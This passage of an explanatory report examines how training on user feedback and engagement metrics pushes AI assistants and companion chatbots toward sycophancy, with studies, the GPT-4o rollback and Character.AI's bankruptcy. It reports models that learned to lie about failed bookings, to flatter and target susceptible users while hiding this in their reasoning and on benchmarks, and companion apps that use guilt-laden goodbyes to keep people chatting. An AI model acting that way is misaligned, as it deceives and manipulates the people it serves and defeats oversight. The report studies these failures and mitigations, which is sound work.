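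In the other two experiments, a total of 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The effects on judgement were larger, and telling people that the reply came from an AI did not reduce them. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

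The live experiment compared a chatbot that approved of the user's actions with one that disapproved, and did not test a balanced one. According to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may well have rated a balanced chatbot as highly as the flattering one, so the 13% probably overstates what a company would lose by making its assistant balanced. It also measures what people said they would do, not whether they came back.

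Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 deployed models with people. On general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of the cases where they took a clear side, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. This second result is weaker evidence of bias because the set included no posters who were in the right, and a model that answered at random would have sided with the poster about 50% of the time.

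The right comparison also depends on what an assistant is for. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter in *Science*, accepts that no single human baseline is perfect. The researchers compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the dispute, and the reply says that friends might have answered differently.

### Learning which users to flatter

An assistant trained on ratings can learn to flatter only the people who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it on those ratings and used the updated model in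 the next round.

They tried four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

- With users who wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, the model learned to encourage it.
- When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error.
- When users were unsure whether to try something risky, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
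- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which isn't realistic. The researchers therefore repeated the first setting with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to identify these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible. Treating the two groups differently earns the most approval, because flattering everyone would annoy the other 98%.

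The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers chose how the susceptible ones would respond. It therefore shows how training on such feedback changes a model, but not how many real people would give that feedback. Earlier messages or saved memories might give a deployed assistant similar clues to a person's character. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them.

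Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason in writing before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Someone checking its reasoning for intent to harm would therefore have missed most cases.

### Training for longer chats, sales and votes

Companies can also base a reward on users' behaviour, without asking for ratings. Chai did this in 2023 with a 6-billion-parameter chatbot designed for entertainment. For each message, a reward model picked one of four candidate replies, a method called best-of-n sampling. Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models in a 30-day A/B test on new users. The figures below are changes relative to using no reward model.

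| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will write another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding replies that kept the conversation going lengthened chats the most but raised retention the least. Avoiding replies that people wanted to replace raised retention twice as much, though it hardly lengthened chats. If the team had judged the first two reward models by conversation length, it would have chosen the worse one for its goal of raising retention. None of these measures shows whether people benefited from coming back.

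El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, rewarded persuasion instead. They had two open models of about 8 billion parameters write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people said which they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the winning versions and, in the variant shown below, also on the simulated people's comments. They then had simulated people compare the trained model's writing with the original model's on new products, candidates and stories. GPT-4o checked both for false claims.

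| Task and model | Comparisons won after training | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The 188.6% increase in disinformation that the paper reports is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the sixth case, training made the model more popular and more accurate, so the trade-off between popularity and accuracy isn't inevitable.

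The paper's summary oversimplifies the trade-off. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from two different training methods. Its election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. The "sales" are also simulated choices between two pitches. In a check with real people, 56% preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, so at least that gain wasn't limited to the simulation.

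### Selection through A/B tests

A company can optimise its assistant for user retention without ever training on that metric. Suppose it A/B tests each set of new versions and launches the one that brings the most people back. The versions will differ in ways that nobody intended, including how much they flatter. If flattery brings people back, the more flattering versions will win more often. Since the next versions are built on the winners, the assistant will tend to become more flattering over many launches.

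The strength of this pressure depends on four things. If the differences between versions follow a normal distribution, the expected increase in flattery from one launch is

m_K × a × c × σ

Here m_K is how far the best of K versions is expected to lie above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The accuracy of the test, *a*, is the correlation between the measured and true effects on retention. The correlation between retention and flattery across versions is *c*, and σ is how much the versions vary in flattery.

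Suppose the share of flattering answers varies between versions with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.3. Choosing the best of ten versions then raises that share by about 0.2 points. Twenty such launches raise it by almost 5 points if each set starts from the last winner and varies as much as the set before. Reinforcement learning has a much larger effect. In the earlier example, one training run raised the share of agreeable answers from 10% to 87%.

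Training on user ratings can also draw on far more information than an A/B test. A choice between ten versions conveys at most 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), while 100,000 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can convey up to 100,000 bits. Training can therefore create elaborate behaviour, such as treating 2% of users differently, whereas an A/B test can favour such behaviour only if one of the versions already has it.

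There are good reasons to think the pressure is weak. Return visits respond slowly, so a short test measures them poorly and *a* is low. People may also come back mainly because the answers are useful, in which case *c* could be close to zero or negative. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that approval attracts people but don't show how much this matters compared with getting a correct answer.

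The estimate changes if the versions come from training on user ratings, because some may then be far more flattering than others. With a σ of 10 points, a single choice would add more than 2 points. If training had made a version very sycophantic, an A/B test judged by return visits would not stop it and might even favour it. This seems a more serious risk than slow drift. A company could check by scoring its past versions for sycophancy and comparing those scores with each version's effect on retention.

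### Rating answers after the consequences are known

One remedy is to collect the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, while the customer knew only what the assistant told them. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. When the researchers trained the assistant on ratings given straight after the chat, it learned to say that products met the requirement when they didn't.

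In the alternative, called hindsight simulation, a language model simulated what would happen next. The simulated customer bought something, found out whether it met the requirement, and only then rated the assistant. The assistant can't raise this rating by making a product sound better than it is, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what it said. According to Liang and colleagues, this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate.

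Real people then tried both assistants, 200 of them across ten shopping scenarios.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Actual benefit was −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and between 0 and 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close the price was to the lowest available. Satisfaction ratings straight after the chat were almost the same for both assistants, so they would have given a company no reason to choose the better one.

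Hindsight training had less effect on general sycophancy. On a separate test, the sycophancy score was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after hindsight training. This may be because the assistant was trained only on shopping, where false claims are easy to expose. A simulation can check a television's resolution, but it is much harder to simulate how someone's sister will react to an apology. For such advice, a company could ask a sample of real users a few weeks later how things turned out, though this would take longer and yield far fewer ratings.

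### Filtering and correcting the ratings

A company can also remove suspicious ratings before training. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and discard it if the assistant had behaved harmfully, whatever rating the user had given. This filter often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions they tried worked best everywhere.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter did not flag this as harmful, and users would also find it harder to notice. In other settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

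The researchers also mixed in standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data but did little to stop the model from encouraging harmful habits. The examples did improve the model's scores on safety tests, so the company would have had a worse problem than before and found it harder to detect.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes correcting the training instead of the data. Its method requires the trained model to agree with users no more than it did before training and, within that limit, keeps it as close as possible to the model that ordinary training would have produced. In the earlier example with two equally good answers, this means subtracting 0.41 from the agreeable answer's reward, which keeps that answer's share at 10%.

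This constraint stops sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove what was already there. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Users are often right, and an assistant that has to limit how often it agrees could contradict them when it shouldn't. Simpler corrections have narrower uses. Asking randomly chosen users for ratings reduces the bias towards people who like giving them, but those users may enjoy flattery just as much. Giving a thumbs-down more weight than a thumbs-up fits Chai's results and OpenAI's remark, quoted by Willison, that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", but this weighting would still penalise an assistant for telling people unwelcome truths.

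### Measuring sycophancy directly

Ratings can't reveal flattery that people enjoy, so a company needs a separate test for it, but standard tests may miss it too. Williams and colleagues ran two published sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language on their trained models, and the scores often hardly changed. The scores did not change at all for the model that targeted 2% of users, which behaved normally because nothing in the benchmark questions suggested that the user was susceptible. A better test would ask the assistant the same question several times, changing only the information it is given about the user, and would use the kinds of conversation found in its training.

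Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy in real use. The company took about 639,000 conversations with its assistant Claude from March and April 2026 and picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another Claude model judged whether the assistant was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly.

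The study found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. The rate was twice as high when users pushed back against what Claude had said (18% compared with 9%), which they did most often when discussing relationships.

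Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship scenarios based on the ways users push back. Claude gave two answers to each, and a second copy of Claude graded them against the company's written description of how Claude should behave, so the reward came from that description rather than from the user's approval. Claude Opus 4.7, trained partly on these scenarios, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and it also improved on other topics.

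Anthropic made this comparison harder for the new model by having it continue real conversations in which earlier models had already been sycophantic. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new scenarios, because much else changed between the two models. It also used one of its own models as the grader, and staff checked only a small share of the grader's judgements by hand.

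Anthropic's 9% sycophancy rate for Claude can't be directly compared with the 51% rate at which models sided with Reddit posters. Cheng and colleagues counted every time a model endorsed someone whom others had judged to be in the wrong, while Anthropic looked for excessive agreement in ordinary requests for advice, most of which probably gave little occasion for it. Sycophancy rates are comparable only when the same grader has judged different models on the same conversations.

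## Companion chatbots designed to prolong conversation

Companion apps such as Replika, Talkie and Character.AI offer a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character to talk to. The conversation is the product, so a user who stays for an hour may be having a good time. This makes time spent a more plausible measure of success than it is for an assistant explaining how to fill in a tax form, where a two-minute answer is better than an equally good ten-minute one. It is still a proxy, because the same hour could also come from someone who tried to leave after 20 minutes and was drawn back in.

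Companies have a financial reason to want long conversations, since most companion apps sell subscriptions or extras and several carry advertising. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) note in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that many of the apps have sessions as long as those on gaming platforms but lose many of their users in the long run.

### Design choices that lengthen a chat

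When a user says goodbye, a companion app can plead with them to stay or ask a question. It can also message the user first, perhaps to ask how an exam went, which brings people back as a notification does. Its characters can claim to miss the user or to have needs of their own, so that leaving feels unkind. The company can also train its model for longer chats, as Chai did, or give it an expressive voice.

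*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which people were asked to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those assigned to text chatted for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, those given a chatbot with a neutral voice for 5.56, and those given one with an emotionally expressive voice for 6.16.

People may chat longer with an expressive voice just because they like it. Prolonging a chat after the user says goodbye is harder to defend, because the user has already said they want to stop. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform can't tell which part of a session goes against the user's wishes, but a company can tell this from a goodbye.

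### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. The share of conversations containing a farewell ranged from 12% to 23% across three sets, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a character before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the character's reply to each goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

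| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Adding Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31%. In the most common appeals, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon or implied that leaving would hurt it.

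The audit doesn't show whether the companies intended this. Users create many of the characters on some of these apps, and a model trained on a lot of romantic fiction may produce clingy dialogue without anyone asking for it. But the appeals came after only four exchanges, so they are part of the apps' ordinary behaviour, and Flourish shows that a company can avoid them.

To test whether the appeals prolong conversation, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then send a goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. To test whether the appeals might also harm the app in the long term, the researchers ran a separate experiment in which 1,137 people imagined using a companion app, read one of the same appeals or a neutral reply, and rated how likely they were to stop using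 the app and to speak badly of it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intent to leave the app (0–100) | Intent to speak badly of it (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
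| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Neediness: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

All five appeals kept people chatting for longer. The largest increase in engagement reported in the paper was 14 times, which sounds bigger than it is because people who got a neutral reply wrote almost nothing afterwards. That appeal added 82 seconds.

The hook prolonged conversations by making people curious, while the other appeals worked partly by making them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain the extra chatting. In 75% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many people stayed a little longer just to be polite. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15.

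Three of the appeals made people more inclined to leave the app and to speak badly of it. Restraint raised the intent to leave by 28 points, neediness by 24 and pressure to answer by 15. Neediness was a poor choice even for a company that cared only about engagement, because it added the least time and raised the intent to leave almost as much as restraint did.

The hook had the largest effect on engagement and no detectable effect on either drawback, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A team that used intent to leave as a guardrail metric would therefore drop the clingy replies and keep the hook. That may be reasonable for a hook used once, but someone who gets the same one every night might tire of it or find it harder and harder to log off. The experiment can't show which is more likely, because it measured what people said after reading one imaginary exchange,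 not whether they came back.

Even a tiny rise in departures would cancel the hook's benefit to the company. If a fraction *c* of users leaves each month, the average user stays for 1/*c* months, so

total time per user = time per month / *c*

Suppose that an average chat lasts 20 minutes, 12% of chats include a goodbye, and 10% of users leave each month. The hook's 82 seconds then add about 10 seconds to the average chat, or 0.8%. If monthly departures rise from 10% to just 10.1%, total time per user falls. An A/B test would need about 1.4 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small rise in departures, but it could detect the extra seconds with far fewer. (Only the 82 seconds and the 12% come from the study.)

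A company can avoid much of this problem by not counting anything that happens after a user says goodbye in its engagement metrics, so that no team gets credit for it. It can also repeat the audit on its own app before each launch, which takes only a few hundred simulated chats and someone to read the replies.

### Heavy use of ChatGPT

The goodbye experiments looked at behaviour over minutes, while the research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology consisted of two studies covering weeks and months. That research linked the heaviest ChatGPT use to the worst outcomes. ChatGPT isn't sold as a companion, but some people use it as one.

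The first study in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The researchers used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as seeking support or expressing affection. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs. A company that looks only at averages could easily overlook these users.

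The researchers also received 4,076 survey responses from the two groups. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority in either group saw it as a friend. The responses may not be representative because people chose whether to respond, and because the survey appeared only on the website while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

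In the second study, a trial by Fang and colleagues, 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a type of chatbot (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). They did not assign how long people chatted. Participants were supposed to spend at least five minutes a day, but their daily averages ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes.

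For a given amount of chatting, people who used either of the chatbot's voices ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who used text. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than people who could choose their topics.

The researchers assigned participants to groups at random, but they adjusted these comparisons for time spent, which the type of chatbot itself affected. If an expressive voice harms people by keeping them talking for longer, this adjustment removes that harm from the result. The trial therefore does not show that it's safe to lengthen conversations with a more engaging voice.

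The findings about heavy use are correlations. People who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier, spent less time with other people, and showed more dependence and problematic use. The researchers adjusted for participants' scores near the start, so heavy users' initial loneliness can't fully explain the results. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT more. A trial that randomly assigned daily time limits would better test whether heavy use causes these outcomes.

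Across all participants, loneliness and time spent with other people fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could have caused these changes.

### Confiding in a companion

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had chosen to use the companion app Character.AI, and 237 of them also shared their chat histories. The paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

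Only 12% of these users gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to say they used chatbots mainly for companionship.

Users who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than the rest, and the gap was wider among those who used the app more intensively or were more willing to confide in it. Stanford University (2026) calls the finding about confiding especially striking, because opening up to other people usually goes with higher well-being. Of the chats in which people revealed a great deal, 61% concerned emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts.

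This study was not randomised. Zhang and colleagues suggest that intensive companionship use may lead people to turn to chatbots instead of friends, but also that people who already feel bad may be more likely to seek companionship and confide in a chatbot. The result on confiding held when people named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, but not when the researchers inferred companionship use from users' descriptions of their chatbot.

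Intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, which seems to contradict the finding about heavy ChatGPT users, perhaps because the two studies measured use differently. Fang and colleagues counted minutes, while the Character.AI survey measured how far chatbots had become part of people's lives, including whether they were proud of using them. A person can score high on the survey's scale because the app means a lot to them. Neither minutes nor attachment is a reliable proxy for well-being, so a company would do better to ask users about it directly and follow the same people over time.

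### Evidence that companions help

Companions also have benefits. Contrary Research quotes a 2024 set of six studies which found that AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than activities such as watching YouTube videos. De Freitas and colleagues attribute such relief, found in earlier work, to people feeling heard. PsyPost describes a separate study of public comments about Replika, in which users credited the app with improving their mood and, in some cases, helping them find meaning in life.

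People can feel relief after a conversation and still be harmed over a longer period. PsyPost also reports on an observational study in which loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and using chatbots for companionship seemed to make them lonelier over time. The short-term and long-term effects would then be opposite, as has been seen with clickbait. The researchers urge caution because their analysis was exploratory, and PsyPost adds that all the findings came from self-reports. The evidence for short-term relief is currently stronger than the evidence for long-term harm.

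### The rise and bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with characters that other users have created. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, and it had 20 million monthly users by February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Many of those users were children.

Several families sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had led their children to self-harm or suicide. In one widely reported case, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot character. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company settled multiple lawsuits in 2026.

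According to the research firm Sacra, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would limit users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day, then end open-ended chat for them from 25 November. Kentucky still sued the company on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls this the first state lawsuit over chatbot harm. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint alleges that the characters' design "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing".

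On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep operating under court supervision. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In court filings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it said it had "a large and engaged user base" but couldn't generate enough cash. It cited high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators.

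Computing alone cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Cheaper hardware and open models brought this down to about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026, but total monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. By August the company was losing $8–9 million a month.

Longer conversations can increase a companion chatbot company's losses. Each reply costs money to generate (PYMNTS, *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship*, 2026), while a subscriber pays the same monthly fee however long they chat. Advertising brings in more when people chat for longer. Character.AI's advertising revenue grew from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month in 13 months (Rijo, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, 2026), but this was far too little to cover its losses.

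Character.ai's bankruptcy is good evidence that a company can fail despite having millions of engaged users, but it does little to show that prolonging conversations caused the failure. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company considered its legal costs a contributing cause, but that its filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without them.

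The lawsuits are the most plausible link between the app's design and its bankruptcy, but the families' allegations remain untested because of the settlements. It is also unclear how much of the legal cost came from features that prolonged conversations and how much from weak protection for children in general. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, three other apps used manipulative farewells more often than Character.AI did.

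Character.ai held an auction in December 2026. A newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property.

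The buyer plans to keep the app running, and existing adult users will keep their characters and chat histories. The sale excludes accounts belonging to under-18s. Before the auction, 42 state attorneys general had moved to block a sale over the privacy of children's conversations. As of 5 December 2026, both deals still needed the bankruptcy court's approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

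## Deciding on a launch when the metrics and the testers disagree

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 won its A/B test before release, but some of the company's own testers disliked it. The main sources on what happened are two OpenAI posts and a New York Times investigation. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short explanation from the following week, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* is a fuller one dated 2 May 2025. The New York Times investigation, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

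### The week of the update

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One of these changes, the thumbs-up reward signal, helped weaken the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these, and a version known internally as HH won.

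| Date (2025) | What the company states | What the Times adds |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Offline tests and a small A/B test look good. Some testers say the model feels slightly off. The company decides to launch. | Users in the A/B test prefer HH and are more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objects. |
| Thu 24 April | The release begins. | |
| Fri 25 April | The release is complete. | Chief executive Sam Altman announces better "intelligence and personality". |
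| Sat 26 – Sun 27 April | Staff monitor use and feedback. By Sunday the problem is clear, and late that night they change the system prompt. | Users complain of absurd flattery. The company decides to return to GG, the version from late March. |
| Mon 28 April | A full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours. | Staff meet in a "war room" to find the cause. |

OpenAI quickly reduced much of the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The rollback took longer because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

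The accounts differ on what the testers said. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of the team said HH felt off, and the Times describes the model as too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a formal objection to HH. If the employees are right, though, OpenAI overruled a fairly specific warning.

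The accounts also differ on the cause. The Times reports that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have caused it together. Nobody has published a test that removes one change at a time, so it isn't clear how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

### Why each check passed the model

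OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. None of the tests used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

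OpenAI used the safety tests that could block a launch mostly to check whether the model would help malicious users. It also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It measured hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and deception, but mainly to track progress. A model could pass all of these tests and still praise a bad plan.

The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, so its ratings would probably have risen even if its answers had not improved. The test was therefore weak evidence that the new reward signal had worked as intended.

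Averages also hide effects on small groups. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test group of 100,000 people would contain about 70 of them, too few to noticeably change an average rating. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.07% of those is 350,000 people.

The test may also have been too short. OpenAI hasn't said how long it lasted, but the company admitted in its first explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. However, a longer test with the same measurements might not have exposed the problem, since return visits had reportedly risen.

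That left the hands-on testers, whom OpenAI expected to catch what the other checks missed. They noticed something but had no power to block the launch. OpenAI writes that it had to choose between their "subjective flags" and positive results from users, and it went with the users' results. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, the developer Willison (2025) calls that decision the biggest mistake.

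### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI described the restored version, GG, as more balanced, and it was more balanced than HH. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said on X made ChatGPT too sycophantic. They report that OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

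If the A/B test compared HH with GG, the live version at the time, a sycophancy test against the same baseline would have missed any flattery common to both versions. A company needs to compare each update with a fixed standard as well as with the previous version.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The chatbot told one accountant that he was living in a computer simulation and a recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued in August, and by November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

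HH can't explain most of these crises, because it was live for less than a week and they continued through the spring and summer. Raine had also begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. The cases are more relevant to GPT-4o in general, including GG, but they can't show how many crises the model caused, because reporters looked for people who had been harmed and had no comparison group. With hundreds of millions of users, some people would have been talking to ChatGPT during a crisis however it behaved. The content of the conversations is better evidence than the number of cases. Discouraging a suicidal teenager from confiding in his family is a serious failure, even if nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

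### A launch procedure

A team that decides beforehand what would stop a launch is less likely to explain away a warning. The following procedure would have addressed most of what went wrong with HH.

1. Before the test starts, name one main metric and a few guardrail metrics. At least one guardrail should be independent of user approval and of every signal used in training.
2. Set each guardrail's margin at the largest loss the team would accept in return for the expected gain.
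3. Launch only if the data rule out a loss larger than the margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.
4. Name the people who can stop the launch, and choose people whose own goals don't depend on the main metric.
5. Release the update in stages, for example to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, with a few days at each stage and the old version ready to return.

Losses within the allowed margin can add up. If each update may lose 2 percentage points on a guardrail, five updates in a row can lose 10 points without any of them failing. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. The team should therefore also limit the total loss relative to a fixed older version.

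A staged rollout would probably have helped in April 2025. OpenAI went from a small test to a full release in two days, and public complaints began at once. Releasing the update to 1% of users first would have reached about 5 million people a week, which seems enough to produce similar complaints while sparing the other 99%. But a staged rollout only reveals problems that somebody notices or measures, so a flattering update will pass every stage if people enjoy the flattery and nobody tests for it.

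### A worked example

Suppose a company tests an update to its assistant on 200,000 users while another 200,000 keep the old version. The main metric, the share of users who return the following week, rises from 60.0% to 60.6%. The data are reasonably compatible with a true gain of between 0.3 and 0.9 points (the 95% confidence interval), so the gain is clearly real.

The guardrail is how often the assistant corrects users who say something false. The company has set a margin of 2 percentage points. Reviewers grade 2,000 relevant conversations from each group, all with different users, and find that the old version corrected 82.0% of the errors and the new one 80.5%.

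If Δ is the measured change, SE its standard error and *m* the margin, the update passes when

Δ − 1.96 × SE > −m

Here Δ is −1.5 points and SE is 1.23 points, so the left-hand side is −3.9. That is below −2, so the update does not pass. The first row of the table shows this result, and the other two rows show what the company might find if it then graded a new sample of 20,000 conversations per group.

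| Conversations per group | Old version | New version | Change in points (95% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 82.0% | 80.5% | −1.5 (−3.9 to +0.9) | Collect more data |
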